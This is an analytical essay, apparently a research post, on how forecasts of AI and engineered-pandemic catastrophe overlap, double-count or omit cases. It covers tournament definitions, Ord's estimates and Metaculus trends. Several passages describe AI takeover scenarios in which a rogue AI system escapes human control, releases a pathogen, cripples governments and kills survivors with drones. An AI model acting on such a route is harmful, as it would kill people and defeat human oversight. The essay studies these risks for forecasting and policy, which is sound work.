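The entrants argued only briefly for taking pandemics seriously. They expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, and thought that losing 95 percent of humanity would be enough to end civilisation because the survivors couldn't reach the remaining fossil fuels without heavy machinery. One reader replied that early detection, quarantine and fast vaccines work against a pathogen whether or not AI helped make it, and that it was unclear how an AI that wasn't superhuman could do the most frightening things people describe. The entrants disagreed, but conceded that they should have spoken to some researchers instead of relying so heavily on published work.

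AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence* gives a rougher split. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton thought that only around half of the existential risk from AI came from misalignment, with misuse among the other causes. This is close to the contest entry's split, but misuse covers far more than biology, so the estimate doesn't isolate the risk from pathogens.

Better-organised forecasts have the same gap. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts estimated for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 10 percent if AI progress is rapid up to 2030 and 2 percent if it is slow. In the rapid case, the median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15 percent, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of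 all catastrophic risk to AI.

Those two thirds must include some biological risk, because forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated the older dangers as substantial risks in their own right, so the two groups might have expected the same pandemic but attributed it to different causes. The institute also describes the outcome as a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" in one place and as an "AI-related" one elsewhere. An attack by a person who had a chatbot's advice fits the second description much better.

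### The figures that made headlines in September 2026

Public interest in these numbers surged after Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Hubinger's estimate alongside those of other prominent people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks.

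| Who | Probability | Outcome | Routes the wording allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% within ten years | AI kills all humans | Any, though his reasons concern loss of control |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | Any |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Any |

Hubinger's estimate is best read as mostly the risk of losing control of AI, with pathogens as one possible weapon. Taken literally, it would also include a group that used AI to make a pathogen and killed everyone with it. But he added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he thought the risk from current models was low and was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better AI systems. The Next Web's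 *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that the figure is his own estimate, not a company forecast.

Amodei's 25 percent is for a much broader outcome than Hubinger's figure. *Experts are highly concerned* quotes an earlier version, in which he gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a billion people would surely qualify, even if humanity later recovered, but it wouldn't count towards Hubinger's figure. Amodei could therefore give the higher number without being more worried about extinction than Hubinger is.

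Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for dangers ranging from people using AI to design biological weapons to systems escaping human control. According to its article *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use the word to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The article lists estimates from 99.99 percent, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. Much of that gap is real disagreement, but nobody knows whether the two were estimating the same thing.

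Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, interprets these figures as the chance that AI gets out of our control and kills everyone, which leaves out misuse. She also gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

Even a carefully worded question may not settle which risks an estimate includes, because people don't always answer the question as asked. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The median was 5 percent for a question about AI advances causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10 percent for a question only about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Loss of control is one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so the second figure shouldn't be higher than the first. Respondents apparently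 didn't consider every route to extinction when answering the broad question, and they could easily have overlooked AI-assisted pandemics too.

### Pathogens as a means of taking control

An estimate that clearly excludes misuse can still include a lot of risk from biological weapons. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI system kills most of humanity with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio listed the launch of "highly potent bioweapons" among the catastrophes to fear from a rogue AI, in a 2023 article quoted in *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* Axios describes a rogue system developing such weapons for human attackers, which would be both loss of control and misuse.

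In *P(doom | no AGI) > 0*, the pseudonymous writer hadad (2026) complains that people on the forum LessWrong now discuss biological risk almost entirely as a consequence of AGI. The writer agrees that AGI is by far the most likely cause of extinction in the next few years, but argues that even a world that stopped all AI development might face mirror organisms within a couple of decades. Considering pathogens only as an AI system's weapon would miss that part of the risk.

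An AI system could also cause extinction with a pathogen that would not do so on its own. Fodor and some of the tournament's forecasters doubted that a disease could kill practically everyone. In the discussion of his post, Aird noted that pathogens are not agents trying to kill everybody. An AI system might be such an agent, and it could use a disease to cripple governments and armies, then kill the survivors by other means. A forecaster can therefore think that extinction from a pandemic alone is nearly impossible and still expect pathogens to play a part in many of the ways AI could cause it.

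One reader went further and argued that an AI with the means and motive to kill a tenth of humanity would probably have the means and motive to kill everyone. Aird wasn't convinced, since some of the AI catastrophes people have described seemed to him about as likely to kill 5 to 25 percent of humanity as to kill everyone. If the reader is right, most of the 2026 panel's 10 percent is existential risk, but if Aird is right, a good part of it could be disasters that humanity survives, including pandemics that people start with AI's help.

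Better defences against disease also wouldn't necessarily remove the biological part of an AI estimate, because a superintelligent system might choose a different weapon, whereas a terrorist group whose pathogen fails may have no other way to kill millions of people.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to dividing up these estimates at all. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, two of which are unavailable for AI risk. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like an AI takeover has ever happened. The other is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to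 extrapolate to large ones, but no such theory exists for technological progress or how governments will respond to it.

The remaining way is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, and judgements of AI risk vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. They also use two hypothetical forecasters to illustrate that a good record on other questions can't settle who is right.

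Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may raise estimates further, since one common rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. They conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should rationally report the higher end.

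This last point is weaker than it looks. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of their range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 10 percent should report about 5 percent. That is half the top figure and 500 times the bottom one, but it isn't an exaggeration, because 5 percent is the chance this person should act on.

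Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is political legitimacy. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind if companies use such forecasts in private decisions. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "experts think it's 10 percent" isn't one. Officials also interpret the numbers in very different ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

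Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that the risk is uncertain and could also be high, and asked why governments shouldn't also want policies that help in that case. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, so it needs the same kind of support as other forecasts of it.

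Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict others. That is reasonable for a ban on open models, which would seriously disadvantage people who have done nothing wrong. It is a weaker objection to cheap precautions such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would be worth having even if AI did not help attackers.

The problem of measuring skill may also have a partial solution. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand deaths to a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to check the forecasts for the smaller losses, and Harford thinks those losses might be some evidence about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under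 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. A good record on small disasters would be some reason to take these figures seriously, but it couldn't show whether the forecasters exaggerate the chance of the largest ones.

Another reader objected that a single probability of doom, however accurate, can't show a government whether a policy is worthwhile, because that requires knowing the risk with the policy and without it. The reader also doubted that anyone could define a world without precautions against AI, since companies have to make their systems controllable to sell them. The problem is more manageable for AI-assisted biological attacks, because forecasters in the 2025 survey of experts estimated the risk of an epidemic both with and without DNA screening and protected models. A government can compare those estimates, which it can't do with Hubinger's single figure of 10 percent.

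## When a catastrophe is both AI and biological

Ord estimates a one in ten chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and a one in thirty chance that an engineered pandemic will. Readers need to know whether a pandemic involving AI could be counted in both figures, or in neither, before adding them together, but forecasters rarely explain this.

A catastrophe could be both AI and biological in several ways. For example, a terrorist could make a pathogen with a chatbot's advice. An AI system that has escaped human control could make and release one. A laboratory could accidentally release an organism that no one could have made for another twenty years if AI hadn't sped up the research.

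### Four possible rules

A forecaster could assign a mixed case to AI or to biology by what kills people, by who decides to do the harm, or by what would have happened without AI. The forecaster could also give mixed cases their own category.

| Rule | Terrorist advised by a chatbot | AI system releases a pathogen | Accident in AI-accelerated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kills people | Biology | Biology | Biology |
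| Who decides | Biology | AI | Biology |
| What would have happened without AI | AI, if the attack would have failed | AI | AI, if the organism wouldn't have existed yet |
| Separate category | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

Classifying a catastrophe by what kills people is the easiest rule to apply, because investigators can identify a pathogen without knowing who made it. The rule also suits people who work on defences, since a respirator works equally well against a terrorist's virus and an AI system's. But it counts some AI takeovers as biological catastrophes only because of the weapon used, and it gives no clear answer if an AI system brings down governments with a disease and then kills the survivors with drones.

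Classifying catastrophes by who made the decision keeps AI takeovers in one category, and it is probably closest to what Ord did. The laboratory accident is harder to classify because nobody decided to harm anyone. I would put it under biology because people chose to do the experiments. If an AI system had chosen the experiments and the researchers had approved its plans without reading them closely, the accident could belong in either category.

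The most relevant rule for assigning AI's share of the risk is to ask what would have happened without AI, but nobody can observe that. Suppose a terrorist has a 20 percent chance of success alone and a 60 percent chance with the chatbot. If the attack succeeds, no one can tell whether the chatbot's advice made the difference. The most anyone can say is that AI accounts for two thirds of the risk (60 minus 20, divided by 60). The rule also needs a time limit, because without AI someone might have made the laboratory's organism twenty years later and had the same accident. In that case, AI brought the catastrophe forward but didn't increase the number of catastrophes in the century.

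If catastrophes that involve both AI and biology have their own category, the probabilities can be added without counting any event twice. But it is hard to decide how much AI involvement should put an event in that category. If it includes a terrorist who used a chatbot only to translate an email, practically every future pandemic that people cause will count as mixed, and the biology-only category will be nearly empty. None of the main estimates has a mixed category.

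The same difficulty affects any question about whether AI was "involved". Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense whose job covered biological weapons, was asked to suppose that people cause a biological catastrophe within 15 years that kills more than 1 percent of humanity, and to estimate the chance that AI was somehow involved. He gave no number, but said that AI would give more people the ability to attack and would help sophisticated attackers enhance pathogens, and that he wouldn't be at all surprised if such a catastrophe were AI-enabled. A number might not have helped much, because one person could reasonably answer 95 percent for involvement of any sort and 40 percent for the catastrophe not having happened without AI.

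People who write about AI often count the terrorist's attack as an AI risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a risk category for catastrophes with more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, and the category includes help with building chemical or biological weapons. Ord would probably count the same attack as an engineered pandemic. A recent AI estimate and his pandemic figure may therefore partly measure the same risk.

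### How the 2022 tournament counted an AI-made pathogen

In their pathogen questions, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament classified catastrophes by what kills people, and distinguished only between engineered and natural pathogens. But in their AI question, which Hadshar reproduces, they asked for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000".

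The Forecasting Research Institute used the same definition of "cause" in a later study. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) restates that AI had to be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. This included any event that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the year before it.

One event could therefore count under both headings. If an AI system released an engineered pathogen that left fewer than 5,000 people alive, the answer to both questions would be yes. The terrorist's attack would also count under both if the chatbot's advice was decisive and he got it within the final year. If he got the advice two years earlier, the attack would count only as biological. The laboratory accident would also count only as biological if AI designed the organism and it then sat in a freezer for three years.

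The definition is ambiguous even for these cases. A chatbot wouldn't normally be the "direct or proximate cause" of something a terrorist chose to do, yet the "but for" test seems to include it. It is also unclear whether the year ends when someone releases the pathogen or when the population falls below 5,000. This would matter for a disease that takes years to kill, one of the possibilities that worry Snyder-Beattie.

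Several teams had pathogens in mind when they answered the AI questions. Hadshar quotes comments about an AI releasing pathogens, accidentally or deliberately, and about the use of more limited AI in work on pathogens.

The later study also suggests that biology was a real part of the AI estimate, at least for its forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight skilled forecasters how much the answers to various questions would change their estimate of extinction from AI. One of the five most informative questions was about biology. The question was whether, by 2030, most of a panel of experts would think that people could make a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction within the following 70 years, with a good part of the panel also thinking it would probably cost less than $5 million. The forecasters expected the answer to resolve 1.37 percent of their uncertainty about extinction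 from AI, compared with 0.28 percent for the best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

If the tournament's superforecasters had applied both definitions strictly, their medians would imply that AI-made pathogens account for a very small part of the extinction risk from AI. Every extinction from an AI-made pathogen would count in both rows, so the probability of these extinctions couldn't exceed the 0.01 percent for all engineered pathogens, which is about one fortieth of the 0.38 percent for AI. Perhaps the superforecasters thought an AI system would need other weapons to reach the last survivors, or perhaps they forgot about AI attackers when they answered the pathogen question. Medians from separate surveys also don't have to be consistent with each other, so this is weak evidence about what any individual believed.

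The tournament's more detailed biology questions might not count a pathogen release by an AI system acting alone, though the extinction questions could count it twice. The detailed questions covered laboratory escapes and attacks by state and non-state actors. Williams reports that a "non-state actor" meant an individual, group or organisation with no official ties to a recognised government, and an AI system acting alone isn't obviously any of these.

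The tournament's totals don't reveal whether participants noticed the overlap. The organisers asked for the total risk separately instead of adding up the rows:

| Superforecasters' medians, by 2100 | Sum of the separate risks | Total when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 8.0% | 9.05% |
| Extinction | 0.47% | 1% |

Both totals are higher than the sums, but they should be lower if the superforecasters had noticed double counting and removed it. The superforecasters may have been allowing for dangers that had no question of their own. The gap could also be an artifact of using medians.

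### Adding up Ord's table

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Wiblin says that the rows of Ord's table add up to one in six. They actually add up to about 19 percent, or one in 5.3:

| Row | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 3.3% |
| Other known risks from human activity | 2% |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 0.3% |
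| Natural risks, including pandemics | 0.02% |

Adding gives the right total only if no two of these could happen in the same century. For two risks A and B, the general rule is:

chance of at least one = chance of A + chance of B − chance of both

Ord's estimates for AI (10 percent) and engineered pandemics (3.3 percent) add up to 13.3 percent. If the two risks are independent, the chance of both is their product, about 0.3 percent, so the chance of at least one is 13.0 percent. Treating every risk in his table as independent lowers the total from 19 to about 18 percent, or one in 5.6, which rounds to his one in six.

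It may seem odd to talk about "both", since humanity can hardly lose its future twice. With independent risks, it means a century in which an engineered pandemic would have ruined humanity if AI hadn't done so already, or the reverse. But "both" can also mean one event that fits two descriptions, such as an AI system seizing control with a pathogen. This kind of overlap could have a much larger effect on the total. The proportions here are invented, and for simplicity the table ignores the 0.3 percent:

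| Part of the pandemic row that is also in the AI row | Total for the two rows |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| A quarter | 12.5% |
| Half | 11.7% |
| All | 10.0% |

The combined risk from these two rows can't be below 10 percent, because the AI row alone is 10 percent. Adding the rows could therefore overstate the risk by at most a third, which is minor when Ord says that each estimate could easily be off by a factor of three. We can't tell from his total for all risks whether he corrected for double counting, because even if four fifths of the pandemic row were also in the AI row, the whole table would come to about 15.6 percent, which still rounds to one in six.

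Events can also be missing from both rows. An AI researcher might count only takeovers and assume that biologists are counting the terrorist with a chatbot. A biologist might count only pandemics that people could cause without AI and assume that AI researchers are counting the rest. To see how much this matters, suppose that everyone agrees on the following invented probabilities, and that no two of these routes overlap:

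| Route to existential catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI takes control without a pathogen | 9% |
| AI takes control with a pathogen | 1% |
| People cause a pandemic and needed AI's help | 2% |
| People cause a pandemic and didn't need AI's help | 1.3% |
| Total | 13.3% |

The published figures would still depend on which routes each row included:

| What the rows include | AI row | Pandemic row | Sum |
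|---|---|---|---|
| AI: everything that needed AI. Pandemics: every engineered pathogen | 12% | 4.3% | 16.3% |
| AI: takeovers. Pandemics: everything that people cause | 10% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| AI: takeovers. Pandemics: only those that didn't need AI | 10% | 1.3% | 11.3% |

The top row of this table is close to the tournament's wording and counts 3 percentage points twice. The middle row is probably close to Ord's approach, and I chose the numbers to match his. The bottom row leaves out the 2 points for people who needed AI's help.

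The pandemic figure more than triples, from 1.3 to 4.3 percent, while the sum changes by less than half, even though nobody has changed their mind about any danger. So a threefold difference between two pandemic estimates might come only from what they include. That can't explain a gap as wide as the one between Ord and Fodor.

### AI as a risk factor

Ord also treats dangers that work through other dangers as risk factors. He measures a risk factor by asking how far total existential risk would fall if it were removed. He told Wiblin and colleagues that removing the threat of war between great powers would eliminate about a tenth of the century's risk, which he puts at one in six. That tenth is one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points, far more than his figure for all natural risks combined.

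Ord gives climate change about a 0.1 percent chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe within the century. He also counts it as a risk factor, and very roughly guesses that it adds between 0.1 and 1 percent in that role. Aird considered whether this meant 0.1 to 1 percent of the total risk, which would be only 0.017 to 0.17 percentage points. He concluded that Ord must mean 0.1 to 1 percentage points, because Ord said climate change was probably somewhat larger as a factor than as a direct risk.

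Ord's reasoning is mostly about attention and cooperation. Climate change uses up goodwill between governments, and it occupies altruistic people who might otherwise work on something else. He was less persuaded by stories in which one disaster makes another worse. For example, he considered a one in 20 chance of climate change so extreme that it makes some other risk ten times as likely. If the other risk is a natural pandemic, which he puts at 0.01 percent, this adds very little:

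0.05 × (10 − 1) × 0.01% = 0.0045%

He thought it more plausible that the ordinary stress of climate change raises the largest risks by about a tenth. If the combined risk from AI and engineered pandemics is 13.3 percent, and would be 12.1 percent without that stress, climate change adds 1.2 percentage points, slightly above the top of his range. A risk factor is important mainly when it affects a risk that is already large.

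Engineered pandemics are the second-largest named risk in Ord's table, so AI could be an important risk factor even if it raises their probability only modestly. AI would then have two figures, the 10 percent for unaligned AI and a separate one for its effect on pandemics:

AI as a risk factor for pandemics = pandemic risk × AI's share of it

Ord doesn't estimate AI's share of the risk from engineered pandemics. If it were 50 percent, AI would add 1.7 percentage points of existential risk through pandemics, about as much as he attributes to great-power war. If it were 80 percent, as the experts' answers in the 2025 survey imply for much smaller epidemics in one scenario, AI would add 2.7 points. Both are much smaller than the 10 percent risk he attributes to AI directly. For climate change, he considers the indirect risk larger than the direct risk.

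This approach works well for the terrorist and the laboratory accident. Both stay in the pandemic row, and AI's contribution to that row is a separate figure. The 1.7 points are already part of the 3.3 percent, so adding them to the table would count them twice. The approach works less well for an AI system that releases a pathogen, since a forecaster still has to decide whether that belongs with AI takeovers or pandemics.

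The imaginary button is also harder to define, because it could remove all AI or only the help that AI gives attackers. Removing all AI would reduce the pandemic risk by less, since it would also eliminate the help that AI gives to people who design vaccines and screen DNA orders. Ord calls something that lowers existential risk a security factor. AI could be a risk factor when it advises a terrorist and a security factor when it helps to find a drug, so a single figure for "AI" would be a net effect, which might be small even if both effects are large.

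Ord also worries that the idea is too easy to use, because nearly everything affects existential risk somehow and people could use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. I think the same caution applies to AI. Calling AI a risk factor for pandemics is not very informative unless you also estimate how much lower the risk would be without it.

### Why the shares can add up to more than 100 percent

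Ord points out that the effects of risk factors don't have to add up to the total risk, because they overlap. The same is true of the shares of a single risk, as in the earlier example of AI advice and a careless DNA supplier. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance of an existential pandemic, divided up as follows. These numbers are also invented:

| What the attack needs | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both AI's help and a careless supplier | 1.5% |
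| AI's help only | 0.6% |
| A careless supplier only | 0.6% |
| Neither | 0.3% |
| Total | 3.0% |

Removing AI's help would prevent the attacks in the first two rows, which make up 2.1 of the 3 percentage points, so AI's share is 70 percent. Removing careless suppliers would also prevent 2.1 points, so their share is 70 percent too. The shares add up to 140 percent because attacks that need both AI and careless suppliers count towards both shares.

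Removing either cause alone would still prevent 70 percent of the risk, but adding the two figures is a mistake. A government that added them would expect its two policies to remove 4.2 percentage points from a 3-point risk, when together they would remove 2.7. Once careful screening has dealt with the suppliers, removing AI's help prevents only another 0.6 points. A published figure for AI's share can therefore become out of date because another defence has improved, even if AI hasn't changed.

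The shares add up if we average over the order in which the causes are removed. Removing AI's help lowers the risk by 2.1 points if it is removed first and by 0.6 if it is removed second, which averages 1.35. The suppliers' average is the same, so the two shares total 2.7. This is a fair way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't predict what either policy would achieve, because each policy's effect depends on whether the other cause has already been removed.

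Shares can also add up to far less than the causes' combined contribution when one cause can replace another. If two companies offer equally capable models and a terrorist would use either, removing one changes nothing because he switches to the other. Each model's share of the risk is therefore zero, even though removing both might eliminate most of it. Each company could truthfully report that its model adds no risk beyond what is already available.

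## The figures side by side, and how they have moved since 2020

Counting an AI-assisted attack under "AI" or under "biology" can change a pandemic estimate about threefold. The outcome and period can matter even more, so the table gives both for each of the main estimates for engineered pathogens. It leaves out figures for smaller epidemics and for AI risk as a whole. The Metaculus row comes from *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, where Tamay has summarised Metaculus forecasts several times. An asterisk marks a figure converted to a risk per century, assuming the annual risk is constant.

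| Who and when | Outcome | Period | Stated figure | Per century | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 2% | 2.2%* | Unstated |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | 0.01% | 0.01% | Unstated |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017, laboratory model | Existential catastrophe | One year | 1.6 to 80 in 100 million | 0.00016–0.008%* | Excluded |
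| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017, power-law model | Extinction | One year | 1.9 in a million | 0.019%* | Excluded |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | Unstated |
| Fodor, 2020 | Extinction | 100 years | 0.0002% | 0.0002% | Unstated |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 0.01% | 0.013%* | Included |
| Tournament biorisk experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 1% | 1.3%* | Included |
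| Metaculus, 2023 | Population falls by 95% or more | To 2100 | 0.07% | 0.09%* | Unstated |
| Snyder-Beattie, 2025 | Threat to human survival | "Our lifetimes", taken as 50 years | 1–3% | 2–6%* | Unstated |
| Snyder-Beattie, 2025, mirror bacteria only | Extinction | About 50 years | 0.25% | 0.5%* | Unstated |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Extinction | 100 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.01–1% | Unstated |

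Three of the estimates are between 0.01 and 0.02 percent per century, and four are above 1 percent. The three low ones don't really agree with one another, because Pamlin and Armstrong's figure is mostly about civilisation failing to recover, the power-law model extrapolates from past attacks and wars, and the superforecasters estimated the chance that practically everyone dies.

The asterisks matter most if the danger grows over time. If the annual risk doubles every ten years, the biorisk experts' 1 percent by 2100 becomes about 4.5 percent over a full century, above Ord's 3.3 percent. Nobody knows whether the experts assumed such growth.

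The last column can't be used to work out AI's share by subtracting a figure that excludes AI from one that includes it, because the estimates come from different people using different methods. With the power-law model's 0.019 percent and the superforecasters' 0.013 percent, AI's share would be about minus 46 percent. Replacing the superforecasters' figure with the biorisk experts' 1.3 percent would make it about 99 percent.

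### Who changed their mind

Ord said 3.3 percent in 2020, the superforecasters said 0.01 percent in 2022, and Snyder-Beattie said 1 to 3 percent in 2025. These are different people answering different questions, and none of them was revising an earlier estimate, so the differences don't show that expert opinion has swung since 2020.

The next table compares some apparent changes with some real ones, using the figures as their authors stated them, except that the power-law figure is for a century:

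| Earlier figure | Later figure | Size of change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020: 3.3% | Superforecasters, 2022: 0.01% | Down 330 times | People, outcome and period |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.01% | Snyder-Beattie, 2025: 1–3% | Up 100 to 300 times | People, outcome and period |
| Power-law model, 2017: 0.019% | Snyder-Beattie, 2025: 1–3% | Up 50 to 160 times | Outcome, period and method |
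| 80,000 Hours, 2020, lowest figure: 1 in 625,000 | 80,000 Hours, 2026, bottom of its range: 1 in 10,000 | Up about 60 times | Whose estimates it quotes |
| Superforecasters, first survey: about 0.1% | Superforecasters, second survey: 0.01% | Down 10 times | Their opinions |
| Snyder-Beattie on mirror bacteria, before the taboo: 1–2% | After it: 0.25% | Down 4 to 8 times | His opinion |
| Metaculus, early version: 0.17% | Metaculus, September 2023: 0.07% | Down 2.4 times | Opinions, and who was forecasting |

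All the changes of more than tenfold come from asking different people or a different question. When people revised their own estimates, the changes were smaller. The estimate fell in these three cases, but the tournament's biorisk experts raised their median slightly while the superforecasters lowered theirs. Ord revisited the risks in 2024 without giving a new number.

The power-law comparison is the easiest to misread, because Snyder-Beattie was involved in both figures and the later one is 50 times higher. The figures cover different outcomes, so his opinion may have stayed much the same.

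80,000 Hours mostly replaced one set of other people's estimates with another, which also makes it look as if it changed its mind. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of extinction risks cites older estimates for engineered pathogens: Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 view that extinction is very unlikely, and Ord's one in 30 from 2020. A reader could easily mistake these for the state of opinion in 2025.

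At least one person's numbers for AI have gone up. Aird lists an estimate by the philosopher Will MacAskill, from 2019 or 2020, of 1 percent for all existential risk this century. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at about 3 percent. That is three times his earlier total, so either he had become more worried or he didn't think every takeover would be an existential catastrophe.

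### The Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus forecasters can revise their answers whenever they like, which makes the site the nearest thing to a continuous record. In 2018, Tamay opened a set of questions there about global catastrophes, defined as a fall of at least a tenth in the world's population within five years, at some point before 2100. The one for biology reads, "If a global catastrophe occurs, will it be due to biotechnology or bioengineered organisms?" The AI question has the same form but asks about an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". Other questions ask whether each kind of catastrophe would reduce the population by 95 percent or more. There is also a separate question on extinction, by jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*

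These are the medians in early 2021 and the most recent ones available:

| Question | Early 2021 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a global catastrophe by 2100? | 25% (222 forecasts) | 33% (October 2025) |
| If so, will it be due to biotechnology? | 24% (175 forecasts) | 23% (July 2025, 222 forecasters) |
| If so, will it be due to an AI failure? | 23% (237 forecasts) | 25% (June 2026, 468 forecasters) |
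| Will a biological catastrophe kill 95%? | 5% (105 forecasts) | 7% (July 2025) |
| Will an AI catastrophe kill 95%? | 66% (148 forecasts) | 45% (December 2024, 241 forecasters) |
| Will humans go extinct by 2100? | 1% (632 forecasts) | 1% (October 2025, about 1,800 forecasters) |

The biology and AI questions are about shares of the total risk, so they don't show whether the risk itself has changed. Multiplying each share by the chance of a catastrophe gives a rough estimate of that risk. Biotechnology's share fell from 24 percent in early 2021 to 23 percent now, but the chance of a catastrophe rose from 25 to 33 percent, so the implied risk rose by about a quarter, from 6.0 to 7.6 percent. Multiplying again by the chance of a 95 percent fall gives about 0.3 percent in 2021 and 0.5 percent now. The same calculation for AI gives 3.8 percent in 2021 and 3.7 percent now.

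So over about five years in which AI changed enormously, the implied chance that it nearly wipes out humanity moved little overall, despite a large swing in between. The median for AI's share had doubled to 46 percent when entrants in the 2023 essay contest used it. It was 36.9 percent in early 2025, when Tamay's question had 380 forecasters, and 25 percent in June 2026, when it had 468.

Forecasters may not have become less worried about AI over those last 18 months, and it would be odd if they had. Half of the 380 earlier answers were probably between 15 and 75 percent, the range that Metaculus showed beside the median. If all 88 newcomers gave low answers and nobody else changed theirs, the median would have dropped to about 27 percent. I don't know whether this happened, but even a change in a single running forecast can come mostly from different people answering.

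Metaculus also has a second way of combining forecasts, which gives more weight to people with good track records. Tamay's summaries use this version, and it shows a different trend:

| Chance by 2100 | Early version, undated | June 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology kills at least 10% | 4.18% | 2.21% | 1.52% |
| Biotechnology kills at least 95% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| AI kills at least 10% | 3.99% | 3.06% | 6.16% |
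| AI kills at least 95% | 1.88% | 1.56% | 3.39% |

By these figures, the risk of a biological catastrophe fell by nearly two thirds, whereas the medians imply that it rose. The forecasters with better track records may be right, but they earned those records on questions that resolve much sooner. The biology question also covers more than pandemics, since a famine caused by a crop disease would count.

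*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* says Metaculus forecasts seem to contradict one another. It found a 0.3 percent chance of extinction on one question, while the catastrophe questions implied a 3.66 percent chance of a 95 percent population fall using the weighted forecasts, or 12.16 percent using the medians. These figures aren't necessarily inconsistent, because a 95 percent fall would leave about 400 million people alive. A related question, listed beside Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve while Earth remains* (2022), gives a 22 percent chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling below that number, though only 44 people had answered it. Multiplying 3.66 percent by 22 percent gives 0.8 percent, which is close to the 1 percent forecast on the extinction question in 2025 but well above 0.3 percent.

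Applying the same 22 percent to biotechnology's 0.07 percent gives an extinction probability of about 0.015 percent, near the superforecasters' 0.01 percent. This may be a coincidence, since the 22 percent covers every cause of collapse.

The shares also add up to more than they should, with the medians for the various causes at one point totaling 132 percent of all catastrophes. Some forecasters may have counted the same disaster, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen, under two causes. But a different group answers each question, so the total could exceed 100 percent even if each forecaster's own answers were consistent.

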